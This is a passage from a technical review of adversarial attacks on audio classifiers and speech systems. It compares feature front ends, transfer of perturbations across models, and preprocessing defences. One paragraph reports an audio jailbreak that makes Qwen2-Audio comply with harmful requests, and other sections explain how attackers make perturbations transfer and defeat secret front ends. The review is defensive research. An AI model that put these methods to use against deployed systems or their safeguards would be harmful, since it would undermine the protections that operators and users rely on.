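The reversed filters did better in every case, so perturbations leave traces at high frequencies that ordinary MFCCs blur. For the keyword spotter, these traces may depend more on the attack than on the network, because the genetic algorithm adds random noise with a roughly flat spectrum regardless of which frequencies the network responds to.

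Nielsen and Tan also split the DeepSpeech recordings into parts with and without speech. With MFCCs, the detector scored 0.970 on the parts without speech and 0.833 on the parts with speech. This fits the measurements on speech commands, where the perturbation was loudest relative to the background around the word.

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 pairs of clean and adversarial recordings for DeepSpeech2, another speech-to-text system. It found, however, that the differences were largest in the lower mel bands. Both findings can be true, since a perturbation may have most of its energy at low frequencies and still stand out most at high ones. The attacks and systems also differed.

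Attackers can also choose where in the spectrogram to put the perturbation's energy. *Dompteur* (2021) narrowed the range of frequencies that reached a speech-to-text system, and the attack then put more of its perturbation inside that range, although it succeeded less often. Recent attacks build in such limits. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) avoids very low and very high frequencies to preserve the sound of the speech. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) keeps the perturbation where the speech is already strong.

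The tool that generates the perturbation can have the same effect. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) makes its perturbations with an audio decoder that produces almost nothing above 4 kHz. The decoder's output was biased towards low frequencies even when its inputs were random, and the attack only strengthened that bias. A perturbation's energy distribution is therefore poor evidence of where a network is weak, unless the researcher compares it with that of a random perturbation made in the same way.

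Removing frequencies from a finished perturbation is a more direct test. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) does this for an attack that makes Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, comply with harmful requests. Frequencies below 1 kHz are an eighth of the spectrum but held 23.0% of the perturbation's energy. On a subset of 50 requests, the full perturbation succeeded 80% of the time, but keeping only seven of its eight frequency bands reduced this to 28%. However, when the attack optimised new perturbations restricted to a random half of the spectrogram's cells, it succeeded 86% of the time in a pilot with 20 requests. Deleting part of a perturbation therefore shows what that perturbation relies on, but the attack can often succeed with a new one that lacks that part.

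## Does the choice of features make a classifier more or less robust?

In theory, the choice of features can make a classifier more or less robust. Feature extraction discards some of the information in a recording, and a perturbation confined to that information does not affect the classifier's output. But feature extraction can also magnify small changes in the information it keeps, so using fewer features does not necessarily make a classifier more robust.

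### What discarding information can do

Suppose that a front end first resamples the recording to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz. A perturbation made only of tones between 5 and 8 kHz then has no effect at all, because F(x + v) = F(x). This stops an attacker who knows nothing about the front end. A white-box attacker computes a gradient that has no energy above 4 kHz, so an attack that follows the gradient puts the whole perturbation where it counts. (FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient for each sample, which puts some energy back above 4 kHz and wastes it.)

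Discarding information therefore helps only if the network would otherwise have been easy to fool there. Take a network that receives two features, c₁ and c₂, and outputs "yes" if w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ is positive and "no" otherwise. For a recording of "yes", the smallest change to the features that flips the answer has an l2 norm of

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²).

If the front end drops c₂, a retrained network has to rely on c₁, and the smallest change is c₁ itself.

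| Features (c₁, c₂) | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Smallest change with both features | Smallest change with c₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 2) | 0.54 | 1 |

In the first row, both features are strong evidence for "yes", and dropping one makes the attack easier. In the second row, c₂ differs only slightly between the two words, but the network gives it a large weight, which may happen in training if the difference is very consistent. An attacker can reverse such a feature with a small change, so dropping it nearly doubles the change the attack needs.

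Discarding information cannot raise the highest robustness a classifier could achieve. Let F(x) be the full features of a recording x, and let T be the step that discards information, such as cutting 40 MFCCs to 13. If a network g classifies the 13 coefficients, then g(T(F(x))) is also a classifier on all 40, with the same robustness. The most robust classifier possible on the full features is therefore at least as robust as the best one on the reduced features. The same reasoning applies to the waveform, from which every front end computes its features. Discarding information can help only by leading training to a more robust classifier than it would otherwise have found, which is possible because ordinary training optimizes accuracy on clean recordings without regard to robustness.

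### What amplification can do

A front end can make a classifier less robust if it magnifies perturbations more than the differences between words. Amplifying every feature by the same factor is harmless. If that factor is ten, the differences between words also grow tenfold, and the network can learn weights a tenth as large.

Taking the logarithm can make a perturbation larger relative to the difference between words. Suppose that "yes" and "no" differ in one mel band, with an energy of 100 for one word and 25 for the other, and that a perturbation raises the energy of a quiet band from 0.01 to 0.11. The difference between the words is 75, which is 750 times the perturbation's 0.1. After taking the natural logarithm, the words differ by 1.39 and the perturbation changes the quiet band by 2.4. A network that ignores the quiet band is unaffected, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that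 a network will ignore it.

The number of features does not predict this effect. In the example front end, the MFCC table has about a sixth as many values as the spectrogram, but computing it involves taking a logarithm, which a plain power spectrogram does not require.

### MFCCs, Fourier spectrograms and wavelets

The broadest direct comparison of features uses environmental sounds rather than speech. In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) trained the same network separately on MFCCs, Fourier spectrograms and wavelet spectrograms. An extended version, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), adds mel spectrograms and several smaller tests.

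The researchers used recordings of sounds such as dog barks, sirens and drilling from three datasets, ESC-10 (400 clips), ESC-50 (2,000) and UrbanSound8k (8,732). They enlarged the data by adding four pitch-shifted copies of each clip. They then turned every clip into a 128-by-128-pixel image and trained a separate ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, for each setting of each representation.

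Esmaeilpour and colleagues then tested each network against six attacks. Three of them, FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, were also used in earlier experiments. Two are versions of BIM, one that stops at the first success and one that completes a fixed number of steps. The sixth, JSMA, is designed to change as few pixels as possible. For each attack, they report the number of gradients computed and a fooling score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a more vulnerable network.

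The table below summarizes their results, using the setting with the highest clean accuracy for each dataset and averaging over the three datasets. The fooling score is also averaged over the six attacks.

| Representation | Clean accuracy | Fooling score | Gradients for C&W | Fooling score with HSV images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 71.6% | 0.97 | 2,259 | 0.69 |
| Fourier spectrogram | 87.3% | 0.97 | 2,568 | 0.76 |
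| Mel spectrogram | 86.3% | 0.96 | 2,696 | 0.69 |
| Wavelet spectrogram | 88.8% | 0.93 | 4,488 | 0.77 |

Wavelets look best on the first three measures. They gave the highest accuracy and the lowest fooling score, and the C&W attack needed about twice as many gradients as it did with MFCCs.

These attacks, however, change the pixels of the image, not the sound. Like all feature-level attacks, they test the network but leave out any amplification or loss in the front end. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that an attacker could rebuild the audio, because a spectrogram and its waveform can be converted into each other. This is roughly true of a full Fourier spectrogram but not of MFCCs, and in the 2020 version of their paper they describe even the Fourier spectrogram as lossy.

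The fooling scores are also hard to interpret because the attacks had no common limit on the size of the perturbation. For FGSM and BIM, the size started at 0.001 and had no fixed maximum. A large enough perturbation fools any classifier, so scores close to 1 are unsurprising. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020), a related study of Fourier and wavelet spectrograms, limited perturbations to an l2 norm of 3 when it tested adversarial training. Before that training, its attacks reached a fooling score of 0.9 with perturbations that were, on average, within that limit.

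The number of gradients measures how long the attack takes to compute. An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance can easily spend twice as long, and a slower attack may still find a perturbation that is just as small.

The last column of the table also casts doubt on the advantage of wavelets, which may partly depend on how the software drew the images. Esmaeilpour and colleagues stored their spectrograms as colour images, normally in red, green and blue. When they encoded the colours as hue, saturation and brightness (HSV) instead, accuracy fell and the fooling scores fell by between 0.16 and 0.28, several times the largest difference between representations in the original images. Wavelets went from the lowest fooling score to the highest, although the sound behind the images was the same. The HSV scores average over several settings, so the two columns are not perfectly matched.

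### Sampling rate, coefficients and accuracy

Esmaeilpour and colleagues also varied the settings within each representation, including four sampling rates for MFCCs. On ESC-10, accuracy fell from 73.2% at 8 kHz to 70.1% at 24 kHz, and the mean fooling score fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Averaged over the three datasets, the MFCC networks at 24 kHz had a fooling score of 0.93, the same as the wavelet networks in the table, so changing the sampling rate made as much difference as switching from MFCCs to wavelets.

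Raising the sampling rate also shortened the time between frames, because successive frames were always 1,024 samples apart, which is 128 ms at 8 kHz but 43 ms at 24 kHz. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the added high frequencies from that of the finer time steps.

Using fewer coefficients did not make the networks more robust here. Networks that received 13 MFCCs were 14% less accurate than those with 20 or more. Esmaeilpour and colleagues call them extremely vulnerable, and attacks on them needed fewer gradients to reach a fooling score of 0.9. Leaving out the orthonormal scaling of the cosine transform lowered accuracy by 7% and the effort the attack required by 8.5%. This scaling discards no information, so both drops must come from how the scale of the numbers affects training and the attacks, or from chance differences between training runs.

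Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude from such results that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. The MFCC results fit this pattern, since in all three datasets the sampling rate with the highest accuracy also had the highest mean fooling score. But the differences in accuracy are small. On ESC-50, the best rate beat the second best by 0.24 percentage points, equivalent to one or two of the 600 original recordings set aside for testing.

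Other results contradict the relation. Wavelets were the most accurate representation and had the lowest fooling score, while the networks with 13 MFCCs were both inaccurate and vulnerable. Among three types of wavelet on UrbanSound8k, the least accurate had the highest fooling score. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that a more accurate network may give the attack more room to search near its decision boundaries, but they did not test this. The relation is best read as a pattern among settings of the same representation.

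### Comparisons that attack the waveform

In a brief test, Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked networks that take the raw waveform as input. Accuracy fell by only 30% on average, and multiplying an adversarial recording by a small random number restored the correct answer. They think this suggests that waveform perturbations are fragile.

A weak attack is a more likely explanation. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) used universal perturbations to attack five environmental-sound networks that take the waveform as input. Its better method, which adds a loudness penalty to the loss, succeeded on 83% to 92% of the test clips.

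Two of those five networks have the same design except for the first layer. One learned its filters from random starting values, and the other used fixed gammatone filters. An iterative attack like the one Vadillo and Santana adapted for speech commands succeeded on 41.2% of the test clips with learned filters and 73.7% with gammatone filters. The penalty method succeeded on 87.6% and 85.8%, at nearly the same SNR, so learned filters gave no advantage against it. The iterative attack had fooled each network on about 90% of the attack's own training clips, but its perturbation for the learned filters carried over poorly to new recordings.

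The same paper reports an attack on a speech command classifier that won a public competition on Google's dataset and also takes the waveform as input. A universal perturbation succeeded on 87.5% of the test clips and reduced accuracy to 19.1%. The limit on the perturbation's l2 norm was 6, compared with 0.1 in the experiments by Vadillo and colleagues, so the result can't show that waveform models are less robust than MFCC models. It does show that a classifier without a fixed front end can still be vulnerable.

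*Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair comparison. For wake-word detection, it compares ordinary log-mel features with features modelled on the auditory cortex. Its reasoning is the most ambitious form of the argument from discarded information. Speech changes over time and frequency in characteristic patterns, and neurons in the auditory cortex respond to these patterns while suppressing steady noise. If a network received only these patterns, an attacker could not change the features without audibly changing the speech.

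The cortical front end passes the log-mel spectrogram through 48 fixed filters, each tuned to a ripple that moves up or down in frequency at a particular speed and spacing. It takes the magnitudes of the filter responses, keeps the largest along each of these two dimensions, and adds back a heavily thinned copy of the original spectrogram. The network after it follows a published Amazon design for detecting "Alexa". The cortical and log-mel versions have a similar number of trainable weights. At one false alarm per hour, both missed 5% of the wake words. At one false alarm per ten hours, the log-mel version missed 7% and the cortical version 10%.

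Kavalerov and colleagues trained three networks with a cortical front end and three with a log-mel front end, then attacked the waveform with universal versions of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W. The l-infinity limits were the same for both front ends, and each result is an average of 12 trials. The perturbations did less damage to the cortical networks at every level of distortion, though the paper shows this only as curves, without a table of values. The perturbations for the log-mel networks were steadier over time, while those for the cortical networks pulsed and had diagonal streaks in the spectrogram.

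The cortical features therefore helped against these attacks but did not make the networks immune. The successful perturbations were audible with either front end, even at an SNR of 25 dB, so the experiment does not show whether inaudible perturbations can succeed. It also did not test individual perturbations, which can be much quieter, or attacks that do not use gradients. The cortical features are computed from the log-mel spectrogram, so some log-mel classifier is equally robust. The fixed filters seem to have led training towards such a classifier.

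### Robustness to ordinary noise

Baranger and Maison provide the best comparison of features on Speech Commands, but they tested ordinary noise rather than adversarial attacks. HuBERT features did best on average, ahead of mel spectrograms, MFCCs and raw waveforms.

They also varied the training data, which mattered at least as much as the features. The table gives the percentage error rate of the best model in each setting. All noisy test clips have an SNR of 5 dB. "Similar noise" means new recordings of the kinds of noise used in training, "other noise" comes from a different collection, and "new speakers" are from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset.

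| Features and training data | Clean | Noise used in training | Similar noise | Other noise | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, clean | 2.7 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Mel spectrogram, noisy | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| HuBERT, noisy | 1.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

With the same mel features, training on noisy data cut the error rate on noisy clips by half or more. The best mel model then did slightly better than the best HuBERT model in noise, but much worse with new speakers. Noisy training had nearly doubled the mel models' error rate for those speakers. Across all 40 network sizes and designs, however, HuBERT features with noisy training improved accuracy much more on average than mel features did, so they depend less on choosing the right network.

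None of this settles which features resist attacks. Ordinary noise pushes the recording in a direction that has nothing to do with the network, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. For a linear score w · x, random noise of l2 norm ε typically changes the score by about

ε · ‖w‖₂ / √n,

where n is the number of samples. The worst perturbation of the same norm changes it by ε · ‖w‖₂. With 16,000 samples, the ratio between the two is √16,000 ≈ 126, or 42 dB. By this estimate, a classifier that just withstands random noise at 5 dB would fail under an attack at about 47 dB. Hwang lowered accuracy by 62% at 45 dB. The close match is partly luck, since real networks are not linear and vehicle noise is not spread evenly over all directions. But the estimate explains how a model can cope with a loud engine and fail under a perturbation that nobody hears.

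Features can rank differently under ordinary noise and under adversarial attack. A test with ordinary noise measures a classifier's average sensitivity in the directions where the noise has its energy. The result of an attack depends on the single most sensitive direction, and a front end can reduce one of these sensitivities without reducing the other.

Training also affects accuracy under attack. Hwang retrained a keyword spotter on FGSM examples at 40 dB, and its accuracy under PGD at 45 dB rose from 21.0% to 85.0%. This gain shows robustness only if PGD computed new perturbations on the retrained network, which needs checking because other research has found that training on FGSM examples gives little protection against PGD. If the gain is confirmed, training changed this model's robustness far more than any known change of features.

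### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have used end-to-end attacks, all under the same limit on changes to the waveform, to compare front ends on Speech Commands. Hwang varied the attack and the training but reports no comparison of features.

Another thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning applied to Automatic Speech Recognition systems* (Serafino, 2023), comes closer. It compared two spoken-digit classifiers, one that takes waveforms as input and one that takes spectrogram images. Both used the same defence, in which a detector sends suspicious recordings to a copy of the network trained partly on PGD examples. On adversarial inputs, the waveform system was 68% accurate and the spectrogram system 74%.

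With about 1,000 test inputs per system, chance in the choice of inputs is unlikely to explain the whole six-point gap. But the waveform network has eight convolutional layers and the spectrogram network has two, and Serafino trained them with different algorithms for different lengths of time. The thesis also gives no common limit for the two attacks. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

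### What a fair test needs

A fair test would measure, for each front end F and its network g, the share of recordings that stay correct under every allowed perturbation:

R(ε) = share of recordings x with g(F(x + v)) = y for all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε has to apply to the waveform, because the same limit on the features would allow different amounts of change to the sound for each front end. Plotting R over a range of limits is also better than picking one, because which front end has the higher R can depend on the limit.

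An attack misses some harmful perturbations, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on R. If an attack suits one front end better than another, the bound is tighter for the first, and the second looks more robust than it is. This happened with the learned and gammatone filters.

Researchers have to tune the attack separately for each front end, trying several step sizes and random starting points and running enough steps for the loss to stop rising. Attacks can use gradients even through an elaborate front end. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), for example, implements a model of the inner ear entirely in differentiable operations and computes perturbations of the waveform through it. An attack that does not use gradients would expose front ends that seem robust only because they hide gradients.

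*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers measurements that show when an attack has failed because of poor optimisation. In one demonstration, PGD on spectrograms of four words from Speech Commands, "up", "down", "left" and "right", lowered a network's accuracy from 99% to zero. The experiment also rebuilt the audio with the Griffin-Lim algorithm and computed new spectrograms from it, to check that the attack still worked after the conversion. It used one front end and limited the change in the spectrogram, so it doesn't compare features, but the same diagnostics would work in a study that does.

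The networks being compared also need to be close in size and clean accuracy. Feature tables of different sizes can give the same design very different numbers of weights, especially in a fully connected layer, so the designs need adjusting. Any remaining difference in accuracy matters less if the test counts only recordings that all the networks classify correctly without an attack.

Comparing front ends also requires training several networks on each, from different random starts. Baranger and Maison's test set has about 11,000 clips, so the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Differences between training runs can easily be larger, and adding test clips doesn't reduce them.

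A useful experiment would compare classifiers trained on 40 log-mel bands with classifiers trained on 40, 20 and 13 MFCCs computed from the same bands. The 40 MFCCs hold the same information as the 40 bands and, with orthonormal scaling, keep the same distances between inputs. If robustness differs between these two, the cause is training or the attack. Any further change at 20 and 13 coefficients would measure the effect of discarding information.

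## Do adversarial examples made for one set of features work on another?

Adversarial examples often work on a classifier that uses different features, though usually less well than on the one they were made for. Nobody knows how much of this drop in success is due to the features, because nearly every published test also changed the network.

An attacker often doesn't know how the victim's classifier extracts features. The attacker can build a substitute classifier, compute perturbations on it and hope that they also fool the victim's classifier. A defender might hope that using an unusual feature extraction method makes these perturbations fail.

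### Why loud perturbations transfer more easily

Suppose that classifiers A and B both recognise a recording correctly. For each, take the gap between the score of the correct word and that of its nearest rival, and let a and b be the gradients of these gaps with respect to the waveform. In a linear approximation, the best attack on A with an l2 norm of ε shrinks A's gap by ε · ‖a‖. It shrinks B's gap by

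ε · ‖b‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between a and b. If the two classifiers have equal gaps and are equally sensitive, a perturbation that just fools A has to be 1 / cos θ times as strong to fool B. For cos θ = 0.25, that means four times the amplitude, or 12 dB more.

The front end affects whether adversarial examples transfer, because a gradient computed through it leaves out whatever parts of the audio the front end discards. The network's weights also affect transfer, so an adversarial example made for one network can fail on another with the same front end.

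*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible perturbations did not transfer between three versions of Demucs, a model that removes noise from speech. When the attack used two versions together and allowed more noise, the third version's output got worse but remained intelligible.

### Two models on Speech Commands

Vadillo and Santana made universal perturbations on one keyword spotter and tested whether they transferred to recordings given to another, which had the same architecture but different weights and a different MFCC computation. The two models had similar accuracy, 85.5% and 82.5%, but the first recognised 99.5% of the "silence" clips and the second only 56.6%.

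The table gives fooling rates on the test clips, in percent, for perturbations made for a single class and for one perturbation made for all twelve classes.

| Class | Single-class, first model | Single-class, second model | All-class, first model | All-class, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 74.36 | 67.02 | 66.24 | 64.14 |
| "no" | 83.77 | 7.19 | 66.23 | 51.20 |
| "up" | 75.45 | 7.95 | 61.89 | 50.26 |
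| "go" | 80.06 | 32.41 | 63.34 | 51.72 |
| "left" | 49.73 | 17.66 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| "silence" | 19.46 | 12.55 | 18.72 | 35.50 |
| All clips | – | – | 46.64 | 38.70 |

The all-class perturbation kept most of its effect, but the single-class perturbations' mean fooling rate across the twelve classes fell from 66% to 23%. Vadillo and Santana suggest that a perturbation that works on many words also works better on other models.

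Loudness may be part of the reason. All the perturbations had the same limit on their l2 norm, but on recordings of "no", the all-class perturbation peaked 8 dB higher than the one made for "no", and on "up" the difference was 11 dB. Loudness does not explain everything, because the "yes" perturbation transferred well even though it was 4 dB below the all-class one.

The all-class perturbation almost never fooled either model on recordings of "left", probably because "left" is the dominant class for both, which suggests that the two models share a weakness. This explanation is an inference, because Vadillo and Santana do not report which wrong words the second model predicted.

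The two models differed in both weights and features, so this experiment cannot show that the features caused the drop in fooling rates. The results also include no comparison with random noise as loud as the perturbation. The perturbation fooled the second model on more "silence" clips than it did the first, possibly only because the second model recognises silence poorly.

### Different training runs, same features

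In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained five small networks in the same way, with the same front end, on the spoken digits "one" to "nine" from Speech Commands. They made targeted adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four. An example counted as transferred only if the other network also output the attacker's chosen word.

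Their basic network passes MFCCs to a recurrent layer and outputs a letter for every frame, and software then merges the letters into a word. They changed one part at a time and retrained all five networks.

| Change to the basic system | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of letters | 99% |
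| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The version with one label per clip is the closest to an ordinary keyword spotter, and it still used MFCCs. Its 99% transfer rate suggests that a new training run alone offers little protection. But the attack had no fixed limit on loudness, and Abdullah and colleagues kept only examples that the source network classified as the target word with more than 99% confidence. Quieter or less confident examples would probably transfer less often.

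Replacing the MFCCs raised the transfer rate from 42% to 60%, but source and target always had the same front end, so this does not measure transfer between different features. Abdullah and colleagues think that MFCCs smooth the input and lead the network to learn smoother decision boundaries, which make transfer harder. As evidence, they report that without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, while with MFCCs it stayed constant. They attribute the fall to the perturbation overfitting to its source network. These results fit their explanation but do not test it directly.

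### From spectrograms to MFCCs in speaker verification

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial examples transfer from mel spectra to MFCCs in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. They used FGSM to perturb the mel-spectrum inputs of one speaker verification model, rebuilt the audio with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, and gave it to a model trained on MFCCs.

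The MFCC model's accuracy fell from 81% on audio rebuilt without a perturbation to 62.25% on the adversarial audio. Guessing would give about 50%. The share of impostors it accepted rose from 16% to 46%. Listeners who had to match a clip to either the clean or the adversarial version were right only 54% of the time.

In another test, the two models differed in both features and training dataset. The attack still worked, reducing accuracy from 81.55% to 58.93%.

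The features in these tests were closely related, because Kreuk and colleagues computed the MFCCs from the same kind of mel spectrum. The mel-spectrum model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 37.5% when they perturbed its features directly, but they do not report how it performed on the rebuilt adversarial audio. Rebuilding the audio may have weakened the perturbation before it reached the MFCC model, so the smaller drop in that model's accuracy may have little to do with the change of features.

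In *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of changing the features from that of changing the model. They made adversarial examples against an older statistical system and tested them on another statistical system and a neural one. The table gives the equal error rate in percent, the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. ε is the maximum change to each feature.

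| Made on | Tested on | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, statistical | MFCCs, statistical | 7.2 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| MFCCs, statistical | MFCCs, neural | 6.6 | 14.1 | 57.4 | 74.3 |
| Spectrogram, statistical | MFCCs, neural | 6.6 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 37.5 |

At ε = 1, the spectrogram attack raised the error rate of the system it targeted to almost 100%, and listeners could not tell the altered audio from the original. The same attack raised the error rate of the statistical MFCC system to only 13.8%. Stronger perturbations transferred much better, as the linear approximation predicts. At ε = 5, the error rate was 50.0% when only the features changed and 25.5% when the model changed too.

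The comparison still changes several settings at once. The MFCCs came from 25 ms Hamming frames with pre-emphasis, and the spectrograms from 8 ms Blackman frames without it. The attacks that crossed features also required rebuilding the audio, but the MFCC-to-MFCC attack did not. ε = 5 means something different for MFCCs than for a spectrogram, so the middle row is not comparable with the other two.

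### Features and settings in synthetic speech detection

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, varied the features more systematically. Their detectors classify recordings as human or synthetic speech. Some use MFCCs or log spectrograms, and others use LFCCs, which resemble MFCCs but have evenly spaced filters instead of mel-spaced ones. These detectors all use the same kind of image-recognition network, a ResNet. Another detector, RawNet, takes the waveform as input.

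The attack, a version of BIM, alters synthetic speech so that the detector accepts it as human. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that also fooled the detector named at the top. The numbers in brackets are how many coefficients were kept or, for spectrograms, the length of the Fourier transform.

| Made on | LFCCs (70) | MFCCs (40) | Spectrogram (2,048) | Waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
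| LFCCs (70) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| MFCCs (40) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Spectrogram (2,048) | 96 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| Waveform | 64 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| Several detectors together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |

Deng and colleagues then tested the same attacks on detectors with other extraction settings.

| Made on | LFCCs (60) | LFCCs (80) | MFCCs (30) | MFCCs (80) | Spectrogram (1,024) | Spectrogram (3,072) |
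|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCCs (70) | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 83 | 98 |
| MFCCs (40) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Spectrogram (2,048) | 98 | 98 | 74 | 96 | 94 | 100 |
| Waveform | 68 | 59 | 22 | 35 | 76 | 99 |
| Several detectors together | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 | 100 |

With the new settings, the average transfer rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower than in the first table. But the settings did not change much. Deng and colleagues used the same step between frames and the same frame length, 1,024 samples, for all the spectrograms, and a longer Fourier transform only pads the frames with more zeros.

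The high transfer rates may also exaggerate how much the detectors have in common. A detector chooses between only two labels, so any error on synthetic speech is the one the attacker wants. Perturbations from every source fooled the 2,048-point spectrogram detector at least 98% of the time, which could mean that it labels almost any slightly noisy recording as human. The paper reports no test with random noise of the same loudness, which would have checked this.

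Deng and colleagues conclude that waveform input protects well against attacks made on feature tables, but the resistance probably comes from RawNet or its training, not from a mismatch between features. In their other results, perturbations made on one waveform detector fooled waveform detectors trained on clips of other lengths at most 1% of the time, even though the input type was the same. In the music experiment by Koerich and colleagues, much louder perturbations made on spectrograms did fool a waveform network.

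### Newer attacks on speech-to-text

Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a perturbation generator on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech-to-text model that takes the waveform as input. Its perturbations raised the word error rate of a similar model, HuBERT, to as much as 19%, but had little effect on Whisper. Xie and colleagues list Whisper's use of log-mel features among several differences that might explain this.

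*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports successful transfer in the other direction, from Whisper to a model outside the Whisper family. Its attack alters learned speech features and generates new audio from them with a neural vocoder, rather than adding noise to a recording. People transcribed the result with a word error rate of only 5.47%. Changes to the speech itself may survive a new front end better than faint added noise, because every front end has to preserve the speech.

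An attacker can also improve transfer by choosing which layer of the substitute network to target. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) found that perturbations aimed at the early layers, which represent basic acoustic patterns, transferred better than those aimed at later ones.

### How much can a secret front end protect?

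A secret front end can probably stop some quiet perturbations made on a single substitute, but it is weak protection against a determined attacker. Front ends for keyword spotting differ in a few familiar settings, so an attacker can build several substitutes and look for one perturbation v that raises their total loss,

Σ L(g_i(F_i(x + v)), y),

where F_i and g_i are the front end and network of substitute i. Deng and colleagues' attack on several detectors together raised the average transfer rate from 79.8% to 86.1%, though it also used more steps and a higher limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can query the victim can use a genetic algorithm and needs no substitute.

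An attacker may already know which features a system uses, because companies often fine-tune a public model on their own recordings and usually keep the features it was trained on. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on public speech-to-text models and tested them, without any prior queries, on fine-tuned versions of those models. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

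Adversarial training can protect a detector more than keeping its feature extraction secret does. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked a fake-voice detector without knowing its feature extraction. The transferred examples succeeded 32% of the time, and adversarial training cut this to 2%.

### An experiment that isolates the features

To measure the effect of the front end alone, a researcher could compute waveform perturbations on a keyword spotter with front end F₁ and network g, then change one extraction setting and keep the weights. This is possible for any setting that leaves the size of the feature table unchanged, such as the window, the pre-emphasis or the constant η. If F₂ is the altered front end, the transfer rate is the share of successful adversarial examples for which

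g(F₂(x + v)) ≠ y,

counting only recordings that g classifies correctly with both front ends when there is no attack.

Switching from 40 MFCCs to the 40 log-mel bands they are computed from does not by itself stop adversarial examples from transferring. If g is a network that takes MFCCs, Y is the log-mel features, and D is the matrix of the cosine transform, then the network h(Y) = g(DY) gives the same outputs from log-mel features as g gives from MFCCs, so every adversarial example made for g also works on h. If a network retrained on the log-mel bands resists some of these examples, the cause is the retraining.

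Other settings, such as the number of coefficients or the step between frames, change the size of the table and require a new network. The researcher would then train several networks on each front end, F₁ and F₂, from different random starts. Let T₁₁ be the average transfer rate between different networks that share F₁, and T₁₂ the average rate from networks with F₁ to networks with F₂. The difference T₁₁ − T₁₂ estimates the effect of changing the front end. It could also arise because the networks with F₂ are harder to fool, so the researcher should also attack them directly and measure transfer from F₂ to F₁.

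Each test should use perturbations at several loudness levels, with random noise at the same levels as a control. It should include both individual and universal perturbations, because the two transferred very differently in other studies.

A first experiment with Vadillo and Santana's two models would take little work. If the models' MFCC tables are the same size, a researcher could run each network with the other's MFCC computation and test the existing perturbations on all four combinations. If the combinations remain accurate on clean recordings, the results would separate the effect of the weights from that of the features.

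## Can altered preprocessing serve as a defence?

Altered preprocessing works well against attackers who don't know about it, but usually much less well against attackers who do. The best result on speech commands comes from AudioPure, which cleans the waveform before feature extraction. In its developers' own tests, it kept accuracy at 84% under an attack that lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 1%.

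Defenders use preprocessing in three ways. Let T be a transformation of a recording x, such as a low-pass filter, and let f be the ordinary classifier, including its front end. The simplest defence outputs f(T(x)) instead of f(x), in the hope that T removes the perturbation and keeps the word. A second defence computes both f(x) and f(T(x)) and rejects the recording if they disagree, because a mild transformation rarely changes the answer for a clean recording but often does for an adversarial one. Defenders can also leave the recording unchanged and train a second network to recognise adversarial audio from its acoustic features.

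An unaware attacker optimises the perturbation against the classifier f alone, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole system. If the system outputs f(T(x)), the adaptive attacker needs f(T(x + v)) ≠ y. If it compares two outputs, the attacker needs both to give the same wrong answer. A defence that has only been shown to work against unaware attackers may fail once an attacker learns how it works.

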